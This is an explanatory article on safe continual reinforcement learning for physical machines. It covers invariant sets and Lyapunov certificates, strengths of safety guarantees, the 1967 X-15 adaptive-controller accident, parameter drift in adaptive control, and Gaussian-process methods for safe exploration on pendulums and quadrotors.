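# Safe continual reinforcement learning on physical plants: keeping a controller safe while it is still learning

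## What it means for a controller to be safe while it learns

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a score for the results, and changes its behaviour to raise the score. Safe continual reinforcement learning concerns controllers that keep learning this way while they run a physical machine, and that must not wreck the machine or hurt anyone. The subject lies between control engineering, where engineers can prove how a machine will respond to commands if they have a decent model of it, and machine learning, which needs much less of a model but usually provides no proof.

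In control engineering, the plant is the machine being controlled, such as a robot, an aircraft or a building's cooling system. Its state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints and the tilt of its body). An action is a command to the plant's motors, valves or control surfaces. A policy is the rule that turns each state into an action, and the reward is the number that scores each step. The learner is the reinforcement learning controller, which keeps changing its policy while it runs as it searches for the one with the highest expected total reward.

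A controller that is still learning has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes exploration as taking actions that seem less than ideal given current knowledge but provide new information. Common exploration rules pick such actions at random or assign optimistic values to whatever is untried, so they do nothing to avoid danger. Much of the theory behind these rules assumes ergodicity, which means that a suitable policy can bring the system from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) rejected that assumption for most physical systems because they would break before they could be reasonably explored.

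### Learning on the plant itself

In most deep reinforcement learning for machines, the controller explores in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and engineers then install the finished policy on the plant. The weakness of this approach is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator and the plant. Engineers narrow the gap by randomly varying the simulated physics and delays during training, so that the policy is trained on many versions of the plant. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* that part of the gap stays hidden until the controller learns on the real plant from real-time data. They also describe a harder class of problems, "unknown unknowns", for which almost no historical data exist and whose timing nobody can predict.

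In machine learning, continual learning means learning from a succession of tasks or conditions without catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier competence as it trains on new conditions. On a plant, it means that the policy keeps changing while the controller is in use. Keeping old skills does not by itself keep the plant safe. *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots by Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), cites simulated tests by Coursey and colleagues in which reducing forgetting did not reliably preserve safety.

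Calling a learning controller safe can mean that its policy will be safe once training ends or that the plant will stay within its limits throughout training, and the two are easy to confuse. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) distinguishes learning a safe policy from learning it safely, and identifies two obstacles to learning safely. The first is that the trial runs must themselves be safe. The second is that the usual methods restart the system after every trial. This is no problem in a laboratory, but many working systems have no safe way to restart, or lose production each time they do.

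An experiment with *safe-control-gym* (2021), a set of simulated robot-control tests, compared several controllers, including a predictive controller with a learned model, a controller with a learned safety certificate, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) with an added layer that corrects unsafe actions. After training, these three respected the limits about equally well, but PPO needed many more training examples to get there. Comparing only the finished policies would have missed this difference, which matters on real hardware because the violations during training would happen on the physical plant.

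Lifetime safety, a term from Cao and colleagues, is the stronger property. It requires the plant to stay within its safety limits at every stage of learning, whether or not the learner ever arrives at a good policy. An assessment of lifetime safety has to include trials of policies that the learner later rejects, as well as recovery and resetting, because Zhou and colleagues point out that physical risk also builds up during these phases.

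### The safe set and the invariant set

A plant with a single number for its state is enough to show why "within the limits" is a poor test of safety. Let it obey

next x = 1.2x + u, with u between −0.15 and 0.15, and the limit |x| ≤ 1.

The state x can represent the tilt of a top-heavy object. With no action (u = 0), the tilt grows by a fifth at every step. The motor can push back by at most 0.15. The safe set, which contains the states that currently break no limit, runs from −1 to 1.

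Suppose now that x = 0.8. The plant is still within its limit, so no alarm sounds, but no available action can keep it there. The best action is the hardest push back, u = −0.15, which gives 0.96 − 0.15 = 0.81. Repeating that push gives 0.822, then 0.836, and the ninth step takes x past the limit to 1.008. At 50 decisions a second, this takes less than a fifth of a second, and any weaker push only shortens that time.

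The tilt grows by 0.2|x| per step and the motor can remove at most 0.15, so the motor can hold the plant only up to |x| = 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. The interval from −0.75 to 0.75 is this plant's largest invariant set, meaning the largest part of the safe set that some available controller can keep the plant inside forever, under stated assumptions. Near the edge of this set, the learner has little choice of action. At x = 0.74 the next state is 0.888 + u, so any push back weaker than 0.138 takes the plant out of the set.

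Here we can find the set with a division. With many state variables and nonlinear dynamics, we often can't find it exactly, so engineers look for a certificate instead. A certificate proves that the plant stays safe without anyone having to follow individual trajectories. The classic one is the Lyapunov function, a kind of artificial energy. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a function that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and strictly smaller after each step under a given policy. If V is such a function, a plant that starts with V(x) ≤ c can never reach a value above c, so the region V(x) ≤ c is invariant. If that region also lies inside the safety limits, the plant stays safe forever.

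With V(x) = x² and the policy u = −0.3x, the plant obeys next x = 0.9x, and V falls to 81% of its previous value at each step. But the command fits within the motor's range only while 0.3|x| ≤ 0.15, so this policy and its certificate cover only −0.5 to 0.5. A policy that pushes back with the full 0.15 whenever |x| exceeds 0.125, and cancels the tilt completely below that, makes the same V fall wherever |x| is below 0.75. A cautious certificate still guarantees safety, but it limits the plant to a smaller region than necessary. In several dimensions the region is commonly an ellipsoid. Cao and colleagues write it as sᵀPs ≤ 1, where s is the state and the designer chooses the matrix P so that the ellipsoid fits inside the safe set. They call the plant safe if every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid stays there.

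### Three strengths of guarantee

Safety claims about learners differ in what they still allow to go wrong. The weakest common form sets a cost budget, a limit on the expected total of violations. Its mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the constrained version by adding a cost c for unsafe steps and a threshold ξ. The learner then has to

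maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ,

where E is the average over many runs, the sums run over the steps t of an episode, r is the reward, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. (The discount for costs may differ from the one for rewards.)

The same budget can permit very different patterns of violation. Suppose the one-dimensional plant incurs a cost of 1 for every step with |x| above 1, without discounting, and the budget allows an expected cost of 1 per episode of 1,000 steps. A policy that exceeds the limit for one step in every episode meets this budget, and so does a policy that stays within the limit for 999 episodes and spends the whole of the thousandth outside it. If crossing the limit wrecks the plant, the first policy wrecks it in every episode. Discounting distorts the budget further by giving later violations less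 weight. With γ = 0.99, a violation at the thousandth step counts about 0.00004 times as much as one at the start. The budget also usually applies to the policy at the end of training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) observes that the established algorithms for these problems generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning.

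A stronger form limits the probability that a violation ever occurs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if, from its starting state, the plant remains in the safe set at all future times with probability at least 1 − δ. Brunke and colleagues' definition of probabilistic safety also includes a weaker guarantee, that each constraint holds with some probability p at each step. With p = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, this allows a violation every two seconds on average.

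A cost budget can sometimes guarantee the stronger property, a limit on the probability of any violation. Every unsafe episode contains at least one violation, so the probability of an unsafe episode cannot exceed the expected number of violations per episode. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 expected violations therefore caps that probability at 1%. Wachi and colleagues describe this as a conservative approximation, because it rules out some policies that meet the probability limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a high-probability guarantee for the learning period. Its algorithm draws a finite number of candidate models of the plant, all consistent with the data so far, and accepts only plans that are safe under every one of them. The proof requires regularity conditions on the plant. The group also ran the method on robot hardware.

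The strongest form requires safety at every step, with no exceptions, as long as the model mismatch stays within a known bound. Model mismatch is the difference between how the plant behaves and how the model used for the safety proof represents it. For the one-dimensional plant one can write it as an extra term w:

next x = 1.2x + u + w.

If w can be anything between −0.05 and 0.05, the motor must keep 0.05 of its strength in reserve for the worst case. That leaves 0.10 to cancel the growth, so the invariant set ends at 0.10/0.2 = 0.5 instead of 0.75. If the bound on w is 0.125, the set ends at 0.025/0.2 = 0.125, which is as far as one unforeseen error can push the plant from zero. With any larger bound, there is no state at which the motor is guaranteed to hold the plant.

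The reserve matters when the model is slightly off. If the true growth factor is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the real invariant set ends at 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. A plant at x = 0.7, which is safe according to the original model, then passes the limit on the seventh step whatever the controller does. The cautious set that ends at 0.5 is still safe, because within the limits an error of 0.05x never exceeds 0.05. But it excludes the states between 0.5 and 0.6, which are also safe. Brunke and colleagues note that robust methods of this kind usually perform poorly for this reason, and that data from the plant can help by narrowing the range of possible error. Much of the work in the field is on collecting those data without leaving the region already known to be safe.

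### The arithmetic of a lifetime

A small risk per decision adds up quickly on a machine that makes many decisions a second. If a controller makes 50 decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking the plant, it will wreck the plant after a million decisions on average, or about 5.6 hours. The plant's chance of surviving n decisions, each with risk p, is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn). For a full day of running, that is about 1.3%.

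The controller makes about 1.58 billion decisions a year, so keeping the risk of failure over the whole year to 1% means keeping the risk per decision to about 6 in a trillion. Testing one machine cannot establish this, because it would take roughly 300 years of running without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is no more than 1%. A claim this strong requires a proof, or physical knowledge that rules out whole classes of failure.

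Safety probabilities for individual steps or rounds can be combined into a lifetime bound even when the decisions are not independent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step on the condition that none has happened before, so the chance of avoiding it over a lifetime is the product of those probabilities. Zhou and colleagues use a cruder bound for successive rounds of learning, in which the probability of a violation in at least one round is at most the sum of the probabilities for each. To keep that total within 1%, a learner that runs indefinitely has to allow a shrinking probability of violation over successive rounds, for example 0.5% in the first and 0.25% in the second. Each round's bound must also be valid for the plant and policy at that time, so an estimate from an outdated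 model does not qualify. Hardware wear can make a model outdated even if the software has not changed.

Mestres and colleagues prove that, under conditions on smoothness and step size, a learner that starts from a safe policy stays within a small margin of its safety constraint through K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the failure allowance for one update. At δ = 0.001, this lower bound falls to zero after a thousand updates. A smaller δ extends the guarantee to more updates, and the number of trial runs per update grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so making δ a thousand times smaller requires less than twice as many runs. But the theorem is about policies, and its constraint may itself be a probability, such as a cap on the chance of collision in one episode, so a policy that satisfies it can still collide. The policies that the group ran on a humanoid robot and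 a small drone had learned in simulation, and the group acknowledges that its implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

Some guarantees cover every step, provided the mismatch between the model and the plant stays within a bound. While the bound holds, the risk at each step is zero, so no risk accumulates. The chance that the bound fails still accumulates over steps.

### Why some knowledge has to come first

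A learner that starts with no knowledge of the plant cannot be guaranteed to be safe. Suppose it must choose between two untried actions, one of which wrecks the plant, and nothing distinguishes them. Either the left action is fatal or the right one is. Before its first choice the learner has the same information in both cases, so it picks left with the same probability q in both. It wrecks the plant with probability q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, and at least one of those numbers is a half or more. This holds for any algorithm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents the same difficulty in terms of reward, as the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and high reward cannot be guaranteed.

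The dilemma arises in the one-dimensional plant when the designer does not know which way the motor is wired. At x = 0.74, a full push in the right direction moves the plant to 0.738 and keeps it under control, but a full push in the wrong direction moves it to 1.038, immediately breaking the limit. A small test push also fails, because it leaves x at about 0.89, beyond recovery. If the plant starts at x = 0, however, a push of 0.01 moves it to 0.01 or −0.01 and reveals the wiring at no risk. This test relies on modest prior knowledge, namely that zero is a safe place to start and that a small command has a small effect.

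Even a careful explorer needs some prior knowledge of the plant to stay safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that explore enough to eventually become optimal in any computable environment. It proves that, unless the true environment offers a way to get near-maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or lose all access to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem covers learners that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Engineers know far more than that about a real plant, which limits the theorem's direct use but also gives them a way to avoid its conclusion. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that without some prior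 knowledge of the task, a learner in a high-risk setting has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable.

Plaut and colleagues group the known solutions to the "Heaven or Hell" problem into three kinds: assume that every error is recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge, or let it ask for help. The first assumption fails on a plant that an error can wreck. In their 2024 paper they proved that, in general, an agent whose rate of questions to a mentor falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent can safely become self-sufficient if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Somebody must again know or assume beforehand that both conditions hold. On a plant that needs 50 decisions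 a second, no human mentor could answer in time, so the help has to come from another controller that engineers have designed and analysed before the learner takes its first action.

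## The X-15 accident of 1967 and the risks of adapting on a live machine

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket aircraft broke up over California, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Its controller had been adjusting itself to changing conditions throughout the flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and only aerospace accident in which crew died aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

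That controller, the Honeywell MH-96, changed only its gains, the numbers that set how far the control surfaces move for a given error, by a rule its designers had fixed. It did not use reinforcement learning, as it had no reward to maximise and did not explore. But like a learner's updates, each change depended on signals from the aircraft it was controlling, so a fault in those signals could alter the controller as well as the flight.

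### What the MH-96 adjusted

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 14 km. Its rocket engine carried it above most of the atmosphere, and it then glided back to a landing. A small movement of the tail surfaces turned the aircraft sharply in thick air but did almost nothing near the top of the climb, where small thrusters steered it instead.

The one-dimensional plant from the previous section shows why no single gain suits both conditions. Let the command be u = −kx, where k is the gain, and multiply it by a factor b for the effectiveness of the control surfaces. Then

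next x = (1.2 − bk)x,

and the tilt shrinks only if bk lies between 0.2 and 2.2. With b = 1, a gain of 1 removes 80% of the tilt at each step. If the air thickens until b = 3, the same gain gives next x = −1.8x, so every correction overshoots by more than the one before. The growth stops when the motor reaches its limit, and the plant then swings from side to side without settling. Engineers call such a self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle.

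The right gain is therefore inversely proportional to control effectiveness, as Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. The MH-96 found this gain without measuring the air. It raised its gain until the loop of electronics and actuators began to oscillate faintly at its natural frequency, a sign that the loop was close to instability. A filter isolated that frequency, and a circuit measured the oscillation's amplitude. If the amplitude exceeded a preset level, a motor turned the gain down. Otherwise, the gain rose slowly.

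The MH-96 worked well for most of the programme. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) rates the aircraft that carried it above the two X-15s with conventional fixed-gain systems for flight outside the atmosphere and re-entry. In 65 flights, the MH-96 had only two persistent failures that affected its performance.

Yet the gain was often wrong. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some of the frequency that the filter passes, so they lowered the gain even when the loop was stable. Too high a gain was more dangerous. Play in the mechanical linkage could stop the faint oscillation from starting, which left the gain at its maximum as the air grew denser. A large, steady command could also saturate the electronics and block the oscillation signal, and the gain then rose past the critical value. NASA records two flights on which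 the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control had used up all their movement.

### The last flight

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, at an altitude of about 27 km, the motor of an experimental probe in a wingtip pod began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Within about 20 seconds of the start of the arcing, Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments. According to Thompson and Welsh, the electrical noise repeatedly pushed the MH-96's gains below the critical level and slowed their return.

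Adams continued the planned experiments. During a wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft banked further than intended and its heading began to drift slowly. The nose was about 15 degrees off the flight path by the time the X-15 reached its peak altitude of roughly 81 km. Adams had switched his main attitude display to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and his later control inputs were consistent with him reading it as if it were in its usual mode. He did not correct the drift. The ground controller, who had no display of the aircraft's heading, told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before Adams reported a spin.

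The spin began at an altitude of about 70 km, at about five times the speed of sound. After three turns the aircraft came out of it, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

### How much of the loss was the controller's

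The original accident board found that technical and aerodynamic problems had added to Adams's workload and that vertigo had contributed to the accident, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft, Sometimes the Rocket Plane Wins*. It recommended a heading indicator for the control room. In the later NASA review, Barshi and colleagues attribute much less of the accident to Adams. They found no evidence that disorientation had degraded his performance during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres. They blame management for not requiring environmental testing of experimental equipment, and both the aircraft's design and the ground team for failing to alert him when signs of malfunction appeared. They judge that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at that stage.

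They also hold the MH-96 directly responsible for the aircraft's destruction, because the limit cycle produced the structural loads that broke it. Pilots were supposed to disengage the system when they switched to manual thruster control, and the evidence indicates that Adams forgot to do so under a very heavy workload. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. The controller did not start the accident, and its part in the drift and the spin is hard to separate from that of the electrical fault and the display. Its clearest contribution came after the spin, when it removed the remaining chance of recovery.

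*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a simulation study by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, gives the controller a larger role in the accident. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive, while the adaptive gains entered a limit cycle. When a modern adaptive controller replaced the MH-96, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault and completed the manoeuvre. The modern controller calculates how much of the error comes from surfaces that have reached their limits and removes that part before it adapts.

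The study concludes from this that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with today's controllers, which is more than the simulation can support. The simulation used an 80% loss to represent the real fault, which acted partly by disturbing the gains. It also replaced the pilot with an automatic loop, which excluded the possibility of a pilot misreading a display, and it did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. The group's later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), more carefully examines how the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

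### A stability proof for a slightly wrong plant

The MH-96 came with no proof that its adjustments would keep the aircraft stable. Theorists later supplied such proofs for a wide class of adaptive controllers. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) then showed that small departures from their assumptions were enough to invalidate them. The article had caused years of argument before it was published, and the journal printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström after it.

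In their best-known example, the designer believes that the plant's output y obeys a first-order equation and wants it to follow a faster reference response y_m to a target r:

dy/dt = −y + 2u (the model of the plant)

dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r (the desired response)

The controller sends the command u = lr − ky. With k = 1 and l = 1.5 the match is exact, but the controller starts without those values and adjusts its gains according to the error e = y − y_m:

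dk/dt = γey, dl/dt = −γer,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, the artificial energy described in the previous section. Take

V = e²/2 + [(k − 1)² + (l − 1.5)²]/γ.

Substituting the equations above gives dV/dt = −3e². V never increases, so the error and both gains stay bounded. If the target is also bounded, the error tends to zero.

The real plant also has a fast lag that the model leaves out. In control notation, where s stands for a rate of change, the lag multiplies the plant 2/(s + 1) by 229/(s² + 30s + 229). It changes which gains are safe, although an engineer could reasonably ignore it because it dies away about fifteen times faster than the plant's own response and has no effect on a steady output. The first-order model is stable for every positive gain k, but the real plant becomes unstable once k exceeds about 17. At that gain it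 oscillates at 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles a second), where the output lags the command by half a cycle. Each correction therefore arrives when the error has already reversed, and adds to it.

An adaptive controller can reach that gain by itself. Suppose the target is constant at r = 2, γ is 1, the gains start at their ideal values, and the sensor adds a ripple of 0.5 sin(16.1t) to the measured output.

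1. A constant target does not determine the gains. The output settles at the target whenever l = k + 0.5, so k = 10 with l = 10.5 works just as well as k = 1 with l = 1.5.
2. The ripple keeps the error from ever reaching zero. Since y is 2 + e, the rule for k adds up 2e + e². The ripple's contribution to 2e averages out over each cycle, but e² is never negative and pushes k upward.
3. A higher k pulls the average output slightly below the target, and the rule for l responds by raising l. The two gains climb together. At first the average output is less than 2% low, so nothing seems wrong.
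4. The climb speeds up, because a higher gain amplifies the ripple. By k = 10, the ripple in the measured output is 2.4 times as large as the one the sensor adds.
5. After a little over a minute, by an estimate that averages over the ripple, k passes 17 and the plant goes unstable.

This is called parameter drift, and Rohrs and colleagues trace it to "infinite-gain operators" in the equations, through which a small, bounded signal can produce an unbounded change in the gains. The proof is algebraically correct, but it assumes a perfect sensor and a plant with no extra lag, and no real machine meets those conditions.

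### Four repairs and what each gives up

Instabilities of this kind led engineers to modify the update rules, and the IEEE Control Systems Society's (2021) timeline of the field shows a period of robust adaptive control after the Rohrs example. Each of the standard modifications stops or slows the drift described above, but has a drawback that can also be seen in the same example.

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small. The ripple in the measured output starts at about 0.53, so a threshold of 0.6 freezes the gains and ends the drift. The designer must know in advance how large the disturbance can be, and the controller will never correct errors smaller than the threshold, which here is 30% of the target.

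Leakage subtracts σk from the rule for k and σl from the rule for l, which steadily pulls the gains back towards zero. With σ = 0.05, k settles near 1.2. But the pull continues when the ripple stops, so leakage discards good settings unless the data keep renewing them. If the target stays constant, k slides within a few minutes from its correct value of 1 to about −0.25, and the plant then responds to the next change of target six times more slowly than intended.

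Projection confines the gains to a range chosen beforehand. If k may not exceed 10, the drift stops at 10 and the plant remains stable, though with a large ripple. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics, for linear plants whose behaviour does not change with time and whose states can all be measured. The range has to contain the gains the plant needs and exclude those that destabilise it. If a fault later requires a gain of 12, the controller cannot supply it.

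Normalisation divides each update by a measure of signal size, such as 1 + r² + y². When both signals are near 2, the divisor is about 9, so the drift takes about eleven minutes instead of a little over one. Normalisation alone does not stop the drift, and it slows adaptation most when the signals are large, which may be just after a fault.

Another remedy changes the data instead of the rule. If the target varies enough, the controller can distinguish k from l, so the gains have no line to drift along. But this means disturbing the plant on purpose, and Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in an earlier report version of the article, warn about sinusoidal targets at certain frequencies. The problem is worse for a reinforcement learner, because it cannot improve without varying its actions.

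### What reinforcement learning adds on hardware

The danger of exploration depends on the plant's state. On the one-dimensional plant with b = 1 and a motor limit of 0.15, any single command keeps the plant inside its invariant set while |x| is at most 0.5. At x = 0.74, a command picked at random from the motor's range has only a 4% chance of doing so. A learner that explores at the same rate everywhere will therefore do most of its damage in the few states where almost no commands are safe.

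The MH-96 could vary its gains only between a fixed minimum and maximum. A neural-network policy may have many thousands of adjustable numbers, and an update that improves its behaviour in recently visited states can worsen it in others. Changing even one number can ruin a working policy. If an update on the one-dimensional plant changes u = −0.3x to u = −0.15x, the tilt grows by 5% per step instead of shrinking by 10%. At 50 decisions per second, a tilt of x = 0.01 grows to only about 0.11 in one second, so the new policy would probably pass a short test, but less than a second later the plant is beyond recovery.

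Delay between sensing and acting reduces the margin further. With no delay, the one-dimensional plant is stable for gains between 0.2 and 2.2. A one-step delay lowers the upper limit to 1, and a two-step delay (40 milliseconds) lowers it to 0.57. A policy trained in a simulator without delay can therefore be unstable on the real machine, even if the simulator is accurate in every other respect.

The X-15 engineers ran into this kind of gap before the MH-96 flew. They had studied the system on analogue computers and flown a similar one on another aircraft, but NASA reports that the first difficulties appeared when they connected the real electronics to a simulator with full-size working controls. The linkages had more play than those of the earlier aircraft, and the surface actuators could not keep up with the commands. The high gains also risked making the tail surfaces resonate. A filter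 against the resonance added delay, which made limit cycles more likely. The engineers had to lower the whole range of gains to find a compromise. A learner that jitters its commands to explore can excite the same kinds of resonance and wear out gears and joints.

If a fall bends a leg or loosens a joint, the data from before the fall no longer describe the robot accurately, and a safety proof based on them may not hold. The next trial also cannot start until a person or a device returns the robot to a starting position. A thousand ten-second trials produce less than three hours of data, but if each reset takes half a minute, the resets add more than eight hours. Anyone who resets the robot by hand spends those hours within reach of a machine whose behaviour nobody can yet predict.

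Some recent experiments, such as those of Mestres and colleagues, avoid these risks by running only finished policies on the robot. These experiments cannot show how a method would behave while the policy is still changing on the machine.

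## Pendulums and quadrotors: exploring only where a learned model proves it safe

Engineers can let a policy change on a running machine if they always know the region of states in which the current policy is safe. This region is small at first because they know little about the plant. Measurements taken inside it improve their model of the plant, and a better model can let them prove that a larger region is safe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a proof in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). The algorithm needs a model that gives the uncertainty of its predictions, and they used a Gaussian process.

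### Predictions with an error band

A Gaussian process fits a curve to noisy measurements and returns two numbers at every point, a prediction and an uncertainty. The user first picks a kernel k(a, b), a formula for how closely the function's values at points a and b go together. It is largest when the points coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, over a distance called the length-scale. After a set of measurements y, the prediction μ and the standard deviation σ at a new point a are

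μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(a).

Here K contains the kernel values between the measured points, k(a) contains those between a and the measured points, I is the identity matrix and s is the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

If k(a, a) = 1 and s = 0.1, σ is 1 everywhere before any data arrive, and one measurement reduces it to 0.10 at the measured point. With a Matérn kernel, a common choice for moderately smooth functions, σ is 0.19 at a tenth of a length-scale from that point and 0.88 at a full length-scale. The error band runs from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, and the safety of everything that follows depends on β being large enough for the band to contain the true function.

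### Growing the certified region

Berkenkamp and colleagues write the plant as next x = h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is the engineers' model and g is its unknown error, which the Gaussian process learns. The designer also supplies a Lyapunov function v and a first policy that stabilises the plant near its target. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

1. It turns the error band on the next state into a band on the next value of v. If v changes by at most L per unit of distance, the upper edge of that band is v(μ) + Lβσ.
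2. It looks for states where this upper edge lies below the present v(x), so that v falls even in the worst case the band allows. A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and demands an extra margin to cover the states in between. The certified region is the largest region v(x) ≤ c in which every grid state passes.
3. Among the actions that are certain, according to the band, to leave the plant inside this region, it picks the state and action with the widest band. It drives the plant to that state under the certified policy, tries the action and records the result.
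4. It updates the Gaussian process, retrains the policy to lower its cost, with a penalty wherever v might fail to fall, and certifies the new policy. If the region has shrunk, the engineers can return to the previous policy.

On the one-dimensional plant, suppose the engineers know only that the growth factor a in next x = ax + u lies between 1.1 and 1.3. In the worst case the tilt grows by 0.3|x| per step, so the motor's push of 0.15 can hold it up to |x| = 0.15/0.3 = 0.50. A test at the edge of this region, from x = 0.5 with the full push u = −0.15, is safe because the next state cannot exceed 1.3 × 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.5. Suppose the sensor then reads 0.45, with an error of at most 0.01. Then a = (0.45 + 0.15 ± 0.01)/0.5, so it lies between 1.18 and 1.22. The worst-case growth is now 0.22|x|, and the certified region extends to |x| = 0.15/0.22 ≈ 0.68. The true limit, for a = 1.2, is 0.75.

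The same test at x = 0.1 would have determined a only to within 0.1, a precision the engineers already had. The useful measurements on this plant are near the edge of the region, where an invalid certificate would do the most damage. They also bring diminishing returns, as a second test at x = 0.68 with an equally central reading would extend the region only to 0.70.

### The guarantee and the simulated pendulum

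The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the region from which the policy actually brings the plant back to its target, and no test takes the plant out of it. This probability covers all rounds of learning together, so, unlike the bound of Mestres and colleagues, the guarantee does not weaken with each update. The theorem also shows that after a finite number of measurements the algorithm has explored at least as much as an ideal explorer that starts from the same safe states and knows the next value of v to within a chosen accuracy.

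The proof requires that small changes in state or action have limited effects, that the sensors measure the full state, and that large measurement errors are rare. The Lyapunov function and the first policy must both be valid. The exploration result also assumes that the plant can reach any state in the certified region. The width of the band comes from

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s bounds the noise, γ measures how much the data could reveal about g, and B is an upper bound on the complexity of g. Someone has to supply B before learning starts.

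The theorem also assumes that the plant never changes. In the version that Berkenkamp and colleagues analyse, each new band can only narrow the earlier ones, so the algorithm never withdraws a certificate. If wear raises the one-dimensional plant's growth factor to 1.25, its true invariant set shrinks to 0.6, but the certificate still extends to 0.68. A controller that learns for years on one machine would need a way to discard old data, which the theorem does not provide.

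The experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod kept upright by a motor too weak to bring it back once it tilts past a certain angle. The engineers' model used too low a mass and left out friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell.

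But the group set β to 2 in this experiment because the theoretical value was too cautious for fast learning. They acknowledge that the check is then valid for each state separately, and no longer for all states at once. A band of two standard deviations covers a Gaussian quantity about 95% of the time, but certifying a whole region requires the check to be right at every grid state in it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can work in simulation, with a weaker guarantee than the theorem's.

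### Tuning a quadrotor's gains

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies the same principle to a smaller problem. It fits a Gaussian process to the controller's performance as a function of a few adjustable numbers, such as gains, rather than modeling the plant. Each measurement is one complete trial on the machine. A setting counts as safe if the lower edge of its error band is above a chosen performance threshold. SafeOpt identifies the safe settings that might be the best or whose trial might prove further settings safe, then tries the one with the widest band.

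In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) reported the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They tuned two gains, for position error and velocity, over a grid of 10,000 combinations. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways. They deliberately included gains that were certain to crash the drone. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser, which uses the same kind of model without SafeOpt's safety rule, would have started with one of these, because the model's uncertainty was highest there.

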